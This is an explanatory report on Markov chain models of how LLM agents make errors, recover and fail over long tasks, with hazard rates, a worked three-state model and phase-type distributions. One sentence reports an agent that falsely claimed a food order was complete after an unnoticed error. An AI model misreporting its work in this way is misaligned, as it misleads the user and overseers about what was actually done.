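# Markov chain models of AI agents that can recover from errors

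## Agents, trajectories and the multiplication rule

A Markov chain model of an AI agent describes a long task as a series of moves between a few states. The simplest version that allows for repair has three: nothing is wrong, something is wrong but the agent can still fix it, or the task is lost for good. Each move has a probability, and these probabilities determine how likely the agent is to finish a task of a given length. Reliability engineers have used such models for decades to study machines that break down and are repaired. The models suit agents built on large language models (LLMs, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) because these agents make mistakes that often do not end the run.

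### What an agent does

An LLM agent works in a loop. The model reads the goal and the record of what has happened so far, reasons about what to do next, and chooses an action, such as a click, a typed command or a call to a search tool. The action changes something in a browser, a file system or another environment, which returns an observation, such as a screenshot, the text of a page or an error message. The agent adds the observation to the record and the loop starts again.

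In the notation that Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, use for agents that operate websites and desktop programs, the record after t steps is

(o₀, (r₁, a₁, o₁), …, (rₜ, aₜ, oₜ)),

where o₀ is what the agent sees at the start and r, a and o are the reasoning, action and observation of each later step. The complete record of one attempt is the agent's trajectory. The agent picks each new action partly at random, with probabilities that depend on the goal and on the record so far. Two attempts at the same task can therefore take different courses, and it makes sense to speak of an agent's chance of success on a single task.

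A harness is the software around the model that runs the tools, manages the model's memory and retries failed calls. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on long tasks in *The Horizon Gap* and report a recurring finding that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness. An error rate estimated from trajectories therefore describes the model and harness together.

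### Success against length

A success-versus-length curve plots the chance that an agent completes a task against the length of the task. Length can mean the number of steps the task requires, which is the natural unit for the theory. The best-known measurements, from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, instead use the time a human expert needs.

METR lets an agent attempt each task several times, scores every attempt as pass or fail, and fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the chance of success as σ(β(log h − log t)), where t is the human completion time and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. When t equals h, the term in brackets is zero and the chance of success is one half, so h is the task length at which the agent succeeds 50% of the time, or T50.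 The slope β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Together with h, it determines T80, the shorter length at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time.

A T50 of two hours refers to tasks that take people two hours. The agent usually finishes sooner, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, because agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A long task, in the relevant sense, is one in which later work depends on earlier work. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many workers could share them out.

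### The multiplication rule

The simplest theory of such a curve takes one line. Suppose a task requires N steps, all of them must be right, and the agent gets each one right with probability p. Then the chance of success is p multiplied by itself N times:

chance of success = p^N.

At p = 0.99 the agent completes a 10-step task about 90% of the time, a 68-step task 50.5% of the time, and a 69-step task just under half the time. Solving the formula for the number of steps shows that success drops to any chosen level s at N = ln(s)/ln(p), rounded up to a whole step.

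| Step accuracy p | Success on a 100-step task | Shortest task with success below 80% | Shortest task with success below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.003% | 3 steps | 7 steps |
| 0.99 | 36.6% | 23 steps | 69 steps |
| 0.999 | 90.5% | 224 steps | 693 steps |
| 0.9999 | 99.0% | 2,232 steps | 6,932 steps |

Each row has a tenth of the error rate of the row above and allows tasks roughly ten times as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) draws the optimistic conclusion that going from 99% to 99.9% accuracy per step makes tasks ten times as long achievable, even though the gain looks negligible on a test of single steps.

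Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that a system with a 1% error rate per step will, on average, make its first error after only about 100 steps of a million-step task. The median is 69, because a few long runs raise the average. To make each step reliable enough for a run that long, they split the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with twenty disks, which takes just over a million moves, into single moves. They then sampled the model repeatedly on each move until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If each sample is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right answer wins the vote with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k). With p = 0.99, the chance of completing the puzzle without an error is about 34% for k = 3 and about 99% for k = 4. Their system completed more than a million steps without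 an error.

The multiplication rule still holds with this kind of voting. Voting rejects the wrong answer before anything acts on it, so the only change is a larger p. Recovery is different because the mistake has already entered the work and the agent has to remove it.

The rule assumes that steps are independent and equally reliable, so the chance of getting a step right is the same whatever happened earlier. It also assumes that any single error makes the whole task fail. Sinha and colleagues state both assumptions explicitly.

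Both are false of real agents to some degree. Sinha and colleagues gave models the trivial task of looking up a number for each word and adding it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, but of these, even the best one run without written-out reasoning fell below 50% accuracy within 15 steps. A constant p would have to be about 0.955 to produce that drop, which is hard to reconcile with a nearly perfect first step, so step accuracy was falling as the run went on.

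Dependence between steps can also raise an agent's success rate. Suppose that on half of all tasks an agent never errs, and on the other half it gets each step right with probability 0.98. Its average step accuracy is 0.99, so the rule predicts 50% success at 69 steps. The actual success rate is 62%, because the agent completes all of the easy tasks and about a quarter of the hard ones. Something like this split appears in METR's data. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

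For these reasons, Chen and colleagues call independent compounding a useful null model rather than an empirically confirmed law. It gives the curve to expect if steps succeed or fail independently, so departures from it are informative.

### Faults, errors and failures

Dropping the second assumption requires terms that distinguish a mistake from a failure. Dependability engineering, the study of when trust in a computing system is justified, has long had such terms. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a later failure, and a fault is the known or supposed cause of an error. The paper stresses that many errors never reach the outside of the system and so never cause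 a failure.

One of the trajectories that Duan and colleagues collected shows an error of this harmless kind. An agent is searching for a flight on Delta's website. At step 3 it selects the browser's address bar instead of the departure field, and at step 4 it types "SEA", the code for Seattle's airport, there. It recognises the problem at step 5, and at step 8 it reopens Delta's site and resumes the search. The fault was presumably a misreading of the screen, and the error lasted from the wrong selection until the agent resumed the search. There was no failure, because nothing wrong had reached the user and the search could continue. Under the multiplication rule, however, this run would count as failed from step 3.

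*CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a contrasting case, in which a user asked an agent running Kimi-K3 to place his usual order at Sweetgreen, a salad chain. This agent also slipped at step 3, when it failed to open his order history, and it kept building on the mistake. The error came to light only at step 43, when the agent falsely reported that it had finished. The two slips look equally small, but the runs differ in whether the agent noticed.

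The line between an error and a failure depends on what the task requires. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, apply these older terms to agents. They note that an agent may recover from a malformed tool call, while an unauthorised disclosure of information is a safety failure whatever the final answer. The agent cannot undo the disclosure. A model of long tasks should therefore distinguish a clean state, in which nothing is wrong, an error state, in which something is wrong but can still be repaired, and a failed state, in which the task can no longer succeed.

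### Markov chains and hazard

A Markov chain is a process that moves at random from state to state in steps, where the probabilities for the next move depend only on the present state. This restriction is called the Markov property. Snakes and ladders has it, since a player's prospects depend only on the current square and future rolls of the dice. Blackjack does not, because the cards already dealt affect which cards can come next.

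The multiplication rule is itself a very small Markov chain. It has two states, clean and failed, and with p = 0.99 its transition probabilities (the chances of each move in one step) are these:

| From | To clean | To failed |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Failed | 0 | 1 |

Each row adds up to 1 because at every step the chain either moves to another state or stays where it is. The failed state is absorbing, so the chain never leaves it. The clean state is transient, which means that the chain eventually leaves it for good.

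Suppose 10,000 runs start clean and 1% of the clean runs fail at each step. At the first step 100 runs fail, leaving 9,900 clean. At the second step 99 of those fail, leaving 9,801. At the third step about 98 more fail, leaving about 9,703. After N steps the share still clean is 0.99^N, which matches the multiplication rule.

The number of failures per step shrinks, from 100 to 99 to 98, but only because fewer runs are left to fail. Among the survivors the risk is the same every time, 1%. This quantity, the chance of failing at the next step given no failure so far, is the hazard. It is the most useful single number for reading a success curve, because any such curve follows from its hazards. If λ₁ is the hazard at step 1, λ₂ at step 2 and so on, the chance of no failure in N steps is

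(1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) … (1 − λ_N).

With a constant hazard, this reduces to the multiplication rule, and T50 is a half-life because an agent has an even chance of lasting another T50 however far it has already come. Ord (2025) proposed this constant-hazard model for METR's measurements in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* A hazard that rises along the way makes the curve fall faster, and one that falls gives it a longer tail.

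The Markov property is a simplification too, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that real trajectories may violate it. An agent that has tried the same broken command five times may be less likely to recover than one that has tried it once, although both are in the "error" state. The usual remedy is to split a state into several, so that the current state includes the relevant history. Each added state brings more probabilities to estimate from data.

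### Required and realised length

In the multiplication rule, N is the number of steps a task requires. An agent may take more steps than this because failed attempts lengthen a run. Wang and colleagues give the example of a task of twenty operations that takes eighty because of repeated failures, so a long trajectory is often a result of errors.

The two-state chain cannot represent such a run, because the agent can leave the clean state only by failing, and it cannot return from the failed state. Modelling the Delta search requires a third state between the two, from which the agent can either fail or return to clean work. Wang and colleagues sketch a chain of this form. How does success vary with length when the agent can recover from an error?

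## A three-state model: clean, in error, failed

The chain that Wang and colleagues propose has three rates. At each step a clean agent makes an error with probability q. An agent in error repairs the damage with probability r, loses the task for good with probability b, and otherwise stays in error. The transition probabilities are:

| From | To clean | To error | To failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 − q | q | 0 |
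| Error | r | 1 − r − b | b |
| Failed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The zero in the top row means a clean agent cannot fail in a single step. It has to make an error first and then lose the task before repairing the error. An agent that sends money to the wrong account can fail in one step, so including such cases requires a fourth rate, the direct loss rate a. The model also has only one error state, so an agent that has noticed its mistake has the same chances of recovering and failing as one that has not.

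A clean stretch lasts 1/q steps on average, and an error lasts 1/(r + b) steps. An error ends in recovery rather than failure with probability r/(r + b), which is the coverage c.

Medical statisticians call this three-state structure the illness–death model with recovery. *Healing, surviving, or dying?*, a projection of patient numbers in Germany up to 2060, uses the model in discrete time and traces it to work by Fix and Neyman in 1951. *The Challenge of Time‐to‐Event Analysis for Multiple Events* (Schmeller, Erdmann and colleagues, 2026) applies it to heart-failure patients, who are at home, in hospital or dead. In a trial of 1,022 patients, 663 died and patients returned to hospital 3,016 times, with up to 27 returns for one person. The conventional analysis stops at each patient's first event, much as the multiplication rule stops at an agent's first error.

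In such a model, the Markov property means that r is the same for a first error as for a fifth, and the same for an error one step old as for one thirty steps old.

### The two decay rates

Let u(N) be the chance that an agent which is clean now has not failed after N more steps, and v(N) the same chance for an agent which is in error now. Looking one step ahead gives two equations:

u(N + 1) = (1 − q) u(N) + q v(N)

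v(N + 1) = r u(N) + (1 − r − b) v(N)

The way to solve them is to look for solutions in which both chances shrink by the same factor, 1 − m, at every step. Put u(N) = U(1 − m)^N and v(N) = V(1 − m)^N, where U and V are constants. The equations then become

(q − m)U = qV and (r + b − m)V = rU.

Multiplying the two together and cancelling UV leaves (q − m)(r + b − m) = qr, which simplifies to

m² − (q + r + b)m + qb = 0.

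This quadratic has two roots, the decay rates:

m₁, m₂ = ½[(q + r + b) ∓ √((q + r + b)² − 4qb)].

The smaller root, m₁, sets the slow rate at which the curve declines over long tasks, because the term with the larger root, m₂, becomes negligible early.

Any solution for u(N) is a mixture A(1 − m₁)^N + B(1 − m₂)^N, and two facts fix A and B. At N = 0 the agent has certainly not failed, so A + B = 1. At N = 1 it still cannot have failed, because failure takes at least two moves, so Am₁ + Bm₂ = 0. Solving for A and B gives the survival formula, the chance that an agent which starts clean has not failed by step N:

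S(N) = [m₂(1 − m₁)^N − m₁(1 − m₂)^N] / (m₂ − m₁).

The formula divides by zero if r = 0 and q = b exactly, but an arbitrarily small change in either rate avoids that.

A simple approximation for m₁ is enough for most purposes. The two roots of the quadratic add up to q + r + b and multiply to qb. If m₁ is small, m₂ must be nearly the whole of the sum, and so

m₁ ≈ qb/(q + r + b).

In this approximation, about q/(q + r + b) of the surviving runs are in error at any moment, and each of those fails at the next step with probability b. The approximation is always somewhat too low because m₂ is a little less than q + r + b. It is accurate when recovery is fast but poor when runs cannot recover.

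### A worked case

Wang and colleagues illustrate the chain with an error rate q of 0.03 and a loss rate b of 0.05. They report that raising the recovery rate r from 0 to 0.25 raises survival at 100 steps from about 0.1 to about 0.6. The more exact figures in this section were calculated for this report from the formulas.

The first case is r = 0.25, with 10,000 hypothetical runs. After one step, 9,700 are clean and 300 are in error. At the second step, 75 of those 300 recover, 15 fail and 210 stay in error, while 291 of the clean runs make a first error. The totals are then 9,484 clean, 501 in error and 15 failed. The third step adds 25 failures and the fourth adds about 32. Failures start slowly because the number of runs in error has to build up first.

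The quadratic gives m₁ = 0.00461 and m₂ = 0.325, so the survival formula becomes

S(N) ≈ 1.014 × 0.9954^N − 0.014 × 0.675^N.

S is 0.64 at 100 steps and falls to one half at about 153 steps, which is T50. The approximation for m₁ gives 0.00455, an error of just over 1%.

With r = 0 the agent never repairs an error, and the roots are q = 0.03 and b = 0.05. Survival at 100 steps is 0.11, and T50 is about 44 steps. An error now takes 20 steps on average to become fatal, whereas with r = 0.25 it is repaired or becomes fatal after 3.3 steps on average. The agent lasts as long as it does only because of that 20-step delay. The approximation gives m₁ as 0.019 instead of 0.03, so it is too inaccurate to use here.

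Recovery therefore multiplies T50 by about three and a half without changing how often the agent errs. Without recovery, the agent would need an error rate of about 0.0052, nearly six times lower, to reach the same T50. Once r is above about 0.05, each further increase of 0.01 in r adds about four and a half steps to T50.

The illustrative rates are optimistic. They imply a coverage of 0.83, while Duan and colleagues saw agents recover from 54.8% of errors on desktop tasks and 32.8% on web tasks. If b stays at 0.05, a coverage of 0.55 gives an r of about 0.06 and a T50 of about 67 steps.

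Reading all these numbers as results for a task that requires N steps is a simplification, because N also counts the steps spent on mistakes and repairs. It is reasonable when errors are brief. With r = 0.25, about 9% of the surviving runs are in error at any time, and the distortion is modest. With r = 0, the share rises towards 60%, and many of the counted steps would contribute nothing to the task.

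### Not failed, or clean at the end

S(N) is the chance that the task can still succeed after N steps. Someone who has to use the work at step N will usually also want it to be free of errors. A report with an uncorrected wrong figure is not finished, even if the agent would have found the mistake a few steps later.

The chance of being clean at step N, C(N), obeys the same pair of equations as survival and has the same two decay rates. Only the starting values differ: C(0) = 1 and C(1) = 1 − q. They lead to

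C(N) = [(m₂ − q)(1 − m₁)^N + (q − m₁)(1 − m₂)^N] / (m₂ − m₁).

For r = 0.25, C(N) = 0.92(1 − m₁)^N + 0.08(1 − m₂)^N, and the second term is below 0.002 by step 10. If success requires the agent to be clean at the end, the success rate at 100 steps is 58%, compared with 64% if it only requires not having failed, and T50 is 132 steps instead of 153. For r = 0, C(N) = 0.97^N, because an agent that can't recover is clean at step N only if it has never made an error, and the success rate at 100 steps is under 5%.

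The two rules resemble reliability and availability, a classical pair of terms in dependability engineering. Avižienis and colleagues define reliability as "continuity of correct service" and availability as "readiness for correct service". An agent can be ready at step N after any number of earlier errors.

The right rule depends on how an evaluation ends. If the agent may continue past step N until it has fixed its errors, any run that has not failed by step N counts as a success. If a checker inspects the work at a fixed point, only a clean agent passes. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) labels trajectory steps in line with the second rule, since a run may contain an error and still succeed if a later step offsets it.

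A stricter rule, which requires every step to match a reference answer, removes recovery from the data. Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) found this in *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* when they tried to fit a related Markov chain to five open-weight models. Their chain has a clean state and two "poisoned" states, one for malformed calls and one for calls that run but are wrong, and no failed state. The models made sequences of up to eight tool calls, each depending on the one before. Every tool transformed a number using constants that the model never saw. After one wrong call, a model had the wrong number and could not work out the right one, so its later calls could not match the reference however sensibly it continued.

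None of the 580 poisoned steps that had a successor was followed by a return to the reference sequence. Chance alone would have produced about 0.006 returns. Noorain and colleagues point out that, under this scoring, a model that corrects itself 20% of the time and one that never does would give identical data. The estimated recovery rate is zero whatever the agent does, and the chain reduces to the multiplication rule.

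The choice of rule greatly affects the success rate in the worked case. The table shows the percentage of runs that succeed at each length, with q = 0.03 throughout and b = 0.05 except in the last row.

| Scoring rule and recovery rate | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never in error | 73.7 | 54.4 | 21.8 | 4.8 | 0.2 |
| Not failed, r = 0 | 94.5 | 82.2 | 43.0 | 11.0 | 0.6 |
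| Not failed, r = 0.25 | 96.8 | 92.5 | 80.5 | 63.9 | 40.3 |
| Clean at the end, r = 0.25 | 88.1 | 84.0 | 73.1 | 58.0 | 36.5 |
| Clean at the end, r = 0.25, b = 0 | 89.7 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 |

### Exponential, nearly straight, or level

Recovery slows the decline in the third and fourth rows, but as long as an error can become fatal, the probability of success still eventually decays exponentially, at the rate m₁.

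This comes from the hazard, which with r = 0.25 is zero at the first step, 0.15% at the second and 0.25% at the third. It reaches 0.45% by step 10 and settles at m₁, 0.46%. At that point the mix of surviving runs has stopped changing, with about 91% clean and 9% in error. From then on the curve is almost the same as a constant-hazard curve that started three steps late.

This is a general property of finite chains with an absorbing state. *Quasi-stationary distributions and population processes* (Méléard and Villemonais, 2011) surveys the theory for animal populations that must eventually die out. A quasi-stationary distribution is a mix of states that stays the same among the survivors even as their number falls. If a population starts with that mix, its extinction hazard is constant. In a finite chain where every surviving state can lead to every other, there is exactly one such mix, and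 the survivors approach it from any starting point. The three-state chain meets this condition whenever q and r are both above zero. Demographers call the resulting levelling-off of the death rate the mortality plateau. *Quasi-Stationary Distributions for Stochastic Approximation Algorithms with constant step size* (2013) gives the version for processes that move in discrete steps, as an agent does.

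Even if a plateau exists in theory, it may be hard to see because most runs may fail before the mix of states settles. Méléard and Villemonais compare the speed of settling with the speed of extinction. In one of their examples, a random walk over 100 population sizes, the effect of the starting point fades at a rate of 0.098. With an extinction rate of 0.001, almost all runs survive until the mix has settled, but with a rate of 0.5, only about three in ten million do.

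For the agent, the gap between m₂ and m₁ determines how quickly the hazard levels off. At r = 0.25 the gap is about 70 times m₁, so the hazard levels off long before many runs have failed. At r = 0 the gap is only 0.02, which is smaller than m₁, and the hazard is still rising when half the runs have failed. It is 2.4% at T50 and eventually approaches 3%. An agent that cannot recover therefore has a more noticeably bent curve than one that recovers quickly, starting flat and then falling steeply. The ratio T80/T50, which is useful for testing models against measured curves, reflects this difference. It is 0.49 at r = 0 and 0.34 at r = 0.25, compared with 0.32 for a constant hazard.

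Survival can tend to zero even when the rates are less regular than these. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), which studies learning agents whose environment is never reset, shows that this happens if the chance of entering an irreversible state at each step (the hazard) stays above some fixed positive number, however small. Survival can level off above zero only if the hazard shrinks fast enough for its sum over all steps to be finite. Resetting the environment at regular intervals limits the chance of failure between resets.

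On tasks much shorter than T50, the exponential is nearly a straight line. In the worked case with r = 0.25, survival drops by 4.3 percentage points between steps 10 and 20 and by 3.8 between steps 40 and 50. In this range, S(N) ≈ 1 − m₁(N − 3) is a good approximation, so each extra step lowers survival by about half a percentage point. The line is inaccurate for longer tasks, reaching zero at 220 steps, where the actual survival is 37%.

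The level shape needs b = 0, so that errors never become fatal. Every run then survives for ever, and the chance of being clean is

C(N) = r/(q + r) + [q/(q + r)](1 − q − r)^N.

The second term vanishes and the curve stays at r/(q + r), which here is 0.25/0.28, or 89%. Reliability engineers call this steady-state availability, the share of time that a repairable machine is working. On average, the agent is clean for 33.3 steps at a time and in error for 4, which gives the same share, 33.3/37.3. A thousand-step task and a twenty-step task are equally likely to end well if the rates hold and every step counts towards the task.

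A measured curve that looks level does not prove that b is zero. Suppose b is 0.001, so that about one error in 250 is fatal. The clean share drops to 89% within a few steps, as before, then falls to 88% at 100 steps and 85% at 500. Few evaluations could distinguish this decline from a flat line, but the agent has a T50 of about 5,400 steps.

### Which rate matters most

Wang and colleagues conclude from their worked case that long-run survival depends mainly on r, but they vary only r, so they do not compare its effect with those of q and b. The table makes that comparison by starting from q = 0.03, b = 0.05 and r = 0.25 and improving one rate at a time by a factor of two.

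| Change | m₁ | Not failed at 100 steps | Clean at 100 steps | T50, not failed | T50, clean at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00461 | 63.9% | 58.0% | 153 | 132 |
| Halve q | 0.00240 | 79.3% | 75.5% | 292 | 271 |
| Halve b | 0.00248 | 78.7% | 70.9% | 283 | 240 |
| Double r | 0.00260 | 77.4% | 73.4% | 268 | 248 |

All three changes nearly double T50, and halving the error rate helps most. Doubling the recovery rate helps least if success means not having failed. This follows from the approximation for m₁, which becomes qb/(q + 2r + 2b) when q is halved, qb/(2q + 2r + b) when b is halved, and qb/(q + 2r + b) when r is doubled. Doubling r always gives the smallest denominator and therefore the fastest decay, and the exact roots have the same order. Between q and b, halving the smaller one helps more.

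Halving q, halving b and doubling r have nearly the same effect when r is much larger than q and b, because m₁ is then close to qb/r. Their effects differ widely when recovery is weak. With r = 0.02, T50 is about 51 steps. Halving q raises it to 83 and halving b raises it to 75, but doubling r raises it only to 59, because an agent that repairs few of its errors still repairs few when r doubles.

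The conclusion of Wang and colleagues is better read as a point about how much r can change. An agent that hardly ever notices its mistakes may have an r close to zero, and better checking could raise it many times over, whereas a sixfold cut in the error rate is hard to achieve. But r also has a limit, because r and b cannot add up to more than 1. When b is 0.05, r can be at most 0.95. At that limit, every error ends at the next step, with one in twenty leading to failure, and T50 is about 476 steps. Raising T50 further requires fewer errors or errors that are less likely to lead to failure.

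Scoring runs on whether they finish clean changes the ranking of the improvements for all but the longest tasks. At 20 steps, the agent in the table finishes clean 84.0% of the time. Halving q raises this to 91.4% and doubling r to 90.4%, but halving b raises it only to 86.4%. On short tasks, most unsuccessful runs end with an error still open, and lowering b does not help the agent fix it. Halving b does better than doubling r only from about 400 steps, where both changes give a clean finish about a third of the time.

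## Larger chains and the distribution of time to failure

The three-state model has two decay rates because a run that has not failed can be in either of two states, clean or in error. A more detailed model might separate errors the agent has noticed from those it has not, or planning from editing and testing. Each extra state adds another decay rate, and solving for the rates by hand soon becomes impractical. The same few matrix formulas work for any number of states.

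### The matrix Q and expected visits

The matrix Q contains the probabilities of moving between transient states in one step. It leaves out moves into absorbing states, so a row sums to less than 1 if a run can end on the next step from that state. In the three-state model, the rows of Q are (1 − q, q) for a clean agent and (r, 1 − r − b) for one in error.

Multiplying Q by itself N times gives Q^N. The entry in row i and column j is the chance that a run which starts in state i is alive and in state j after N steps. Adding up the chances over all states gives survival:

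S(N) = π Q^N **1**,

where π is a row of starting probabilities and **1** is a column of ones. With π = (1, 0), this is the survival formula for an agent that starts clean.

Kemeny and Snell (1976), in *Finite Markov Chains*, build most of their theory of such chains on one further matrix, the fundamental matrix:

F = (I − Q)⁻¹ = I + Q + Q² + Q³ + …

Here I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Kemeny and Snell write N for the fundamental matrix, but this report uses N for task length. Each term of the sum gives the chance that a run is in state j after the corresponding number of steps, so the total is the expected number of steps the run spends in state j, counting the start.

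Each row of F adds up to the mean number of steps before the run ends, starting from that row's state. If the column s holds each state's chance of succeeding in one step, the entries of Fs are the chances of eventually succeeding from each state. Replacing s with f, the column of one-step chances of failing, gives the chances of eventually failing.

### A four-state example

Suppose the agent with q = 0.03, r = 0.25 and b = 0.05 can also finish its task. At each clean step it finishes with probability 0.02, so the work would take 50 steps on average if nothing went wrong. The chain now has two transient and two absorbing states:

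| From | To clean | To error | To finished | To failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Error | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.05 |

The rows of I − Q are (0.05, −0.03) and (−0.25, 0.30). Inverting a two-by-two matrix means swapping the diagonal entries, changing the signs of the other two, and dividing everything by the determinant, which is 0.05 × 0.30 − 0.03 × 0.25 = 0.0075. The rows of F are then (40, 4) and (33.3, 6.7).

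| Start | Expected clean steps | Expected steps in error | Mean length of run | Finishes | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 40 | 4 | 44 | 80% | 20% |
| Error | 33.3 | 6.7 | 40 | 66.7% | 33.3% |

An agent that starts clean spends 40 steps in the clean state on average, with a 0.02 chance of finishing at each, so its probability of finishing is 0.8. It spends 4 steps in the error state on average, with a 0.05 chance of failing at each, so its probability of failing is 0.2.

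A direct calculation confirms the 80%. An agent with no unrepaired errors finishes the task before making an error with probability 0.4 and makes an error first with probability 0.6. It repairs an error with probability 5/6, which returns it to the error-free state. The probability R of eventual success therefore satisfies R = 0.4 + 0.6 × (5/6) × R, so R = 0.8.

Kemeny and Snell also give a formula for the variance of the run length. In this example the variance is 1,860, so the standard deviation is 43 steps, almost as large as the mean. The length of any one run is therefore hard to predict from the mean.

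### Phase-type distributions and the shape of the hazard

The time that a finite Markov chain takes to reach an absorbing state has a phase-type distribution. *Random Reward Phase-Type Distributions With Applications in Latent Severity Modeling* (Pauli and Futschik, 2026) gives the version for chains that move in discrete steps. When failure is the only way for a run to end, the probability that it fails at step n is π Q^(n−1) f, because the run must survive n − 1 steps and then fail from whatever state it has reached.

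Given enough phases, phase-type distributions can approximate any distribution of nonnegative times as closely as desired. *Extending Causal Metamodeling to a Non-Markovian Queue* (Amaranath, Bhide and colleagues, 2026) cites the mathematician Marcel Neuts for this result. A chain with many states can fit almost any success curve, so a good fit is weak evidence that the states correspond to anything the agent does.

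The hazard is easier to interpret. Technion's lecture note *Hazard-rate representation for Phase-Type distributions* expresses it as the average of the states' failure rates, weighted by the share of surviving runs in each state. With fixed rates, the hazard can change only as surviving runs move between safer and more dangerous states or as runs in dangerous states fail.

With only one transient state, the surviving runs are always in it and the hazard is constant. If all runs start far from failure and must pass through several stages before they can fail, the hazard rises as they approach the last stage. An agent that loses the task at its third unrepaired mistake has this structure. If some runs start in more dangerous states than others, those runs fail first and the hazard falls.

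| Structure | Hazard at the first step | Hazard in the long run | T80/T50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state, 3% loss per step | 3% | 3% | 0.32 |
| Two stages in series, 3% then 5% | 0 | 3% | 0.49 |
| Three stages in series, 3% each | 0 | 3% | 0.58 |
| Half the runs lose 5% per step, half 0.5% | 2.75% | 0.5% | 0.24 |

The two-stage chain is the agent with r = 0 from the worked case of the three-state model. Adding stages makes the success curve flatter at first and steeper later, but it takes many stages to produce a sharp drop. *Phase-Type Representations for Strong Stability Preserving Runge–Kutta Methods* (Weng, Yu and Zhu, 2026) gives the moments for equal stages in continuous time, which imply that with s stages the standard deviation of the time to failure is 1/√s of the mean. Reducing it to a tenth of the mean takes 100 stages.

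The shape of the hazard depends on the starting state as well as the chain's structure. In *Understanding the Shape of the Hazard Rate*, Aalen and Gjessing (2001) studied a chain of five states in a row, in which a process moves away from failure at rate 1.5 and towards it at rate 1. The hazard fell over time when the process started next to failure, rose when it started at the far end, and rose and then fell when it started in the middle. All three hazards approached the same limit, 0.037.

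A falling hazard therefore has two possible explanations. Aalen and Gjessing give the example of patients after a heart attack, whose death rate is very high at first and then drops sharply. Some patients may be much frailer than others and die early, or all may start in a critical state from which the survivors soon improve. The three-state agent shows the second effect if it starts in error, for instance by inheriting a broken repository. With r = 0.25, its hazard is 5% at the first step, 3.7% at the second and 2.7% at the third, and then falls towards the usual 0.46%.

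Comparing two groups of runs can help separate these cases. Aalen and Gjessing show that when groups differ only in where they start, the ratio of their hazards tends to 1. In their example with different underlying rates, a gap between the hazards remained.

### Why every finite chain has a geometric tail

Two rough bounds show that the hazard of a finite chain with fixed rates cannot keep falling towards zero or rising without limit. The three-state agent with r = 0.25 stays clean for N steps in a row with probability 0.97^N, so its probability of surviving N steps is at least that high.

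The upper bound uses the same argument that LibreTexts' *Absorbing Markov Chains* uses to prove that absorption is certain. A clean agent has a 0.15% chance of failing within two steps, and an agent in error has a higher chance. So at most 99.85% of the runs alive at any moment are still alive two steps later. Survival after an even number of steps N is therefore at most 0.9985^(N/2). At 100 steps, the two bounds are 4.8% and 93%, and the true value is 64%. Both bounds shrink geometrically, by a constant factor per step.

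The eigenvalues of Q give the exact rate. An eigenvalue is a factor by which one step of the chain multiplies some particular combination of states without changing its proportions. For the three-state agent the eigenvalues are 1 − m₁ and 1 − m₂, or 0.9954 and 0.675. With more states, survival is generally a weighted sum of powers of the eigenvalues. The term with the largest eigenvalue, ρ, outlasts the others, so

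S(N) ≈ Cρ^N

for some constant C, and the hazard settles at 1 − ρ.

The hazard can approach this limit slowly. In a chain with several equal stages, the eigenvalues coincide, and a power of N multiplies ρ^N. With three stages, each with a 3% chance of being left at each step, the hazard is 1.6% after 100 steps and only 2.6% after 500, when about one run in 30,000 is left.

A finite chain therefore cannot produce some well-known survival curves. One is the power law S(N) = 10/(10 + N), which drops to one half at 10 steps, one quarter at 30 and one eighth at 70, so each halving takes twice as long as the one before. Its hazard tends to zero, whereas the hazard of a finite chain tends to 1 − ρ, which is above zero. The hazard of a stretched exponential, exp(−(N/τ)^β) with β below 1, also tends to zero. With β above 1, the curve eventually falls faster than any geometric curve, which the lower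 bound rules out.

A finite chain can still approximate a power law over a limited number of steps. Suppose that 71% of runs start in a state where 4.1% fail per step, 28% in one where 20.5% fail and 1% in one where 46.7% fail. The share of runs that have not failed after N steps is then within half a percentage point of 10/(10 + N) at 10 steps. It is 31% instead of 33% at 20 steps, and 1.1% instead of 9.1% at 100 steps.

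Matching the power law at every length requires infinitely many states or changing rates. One way is to give each run its own constant failure rate λ, drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 0.1, so that the run survives N steps with probability e^(−λN). Another is to give every run the same hazard, 1/(10 + n) at step n. Both give an overall survival probability of exactly 10/(10 + N), so the curve alone cannot show whether agents become more reliable during a run or whether the unreliable runs fail early.

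Even with infinitely many states, the hazard need not fall to zero. Aalen and Gjessing consider a process that drifts towards failure along an endless row of states, and its hazard settles at a constant above zero.

### Step budgets and task lengths

Success can be plotted against the number of steps an agent may take or against the number the task requires. The two curves are easy to confuse because both have steps on the horizontal axis.

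Tran-Truong and Le (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, work with the step budget. They model an agent as an absorbing chain with a success state and a failed state, which they fit to execution logs. The chance of reaching success within d steps is

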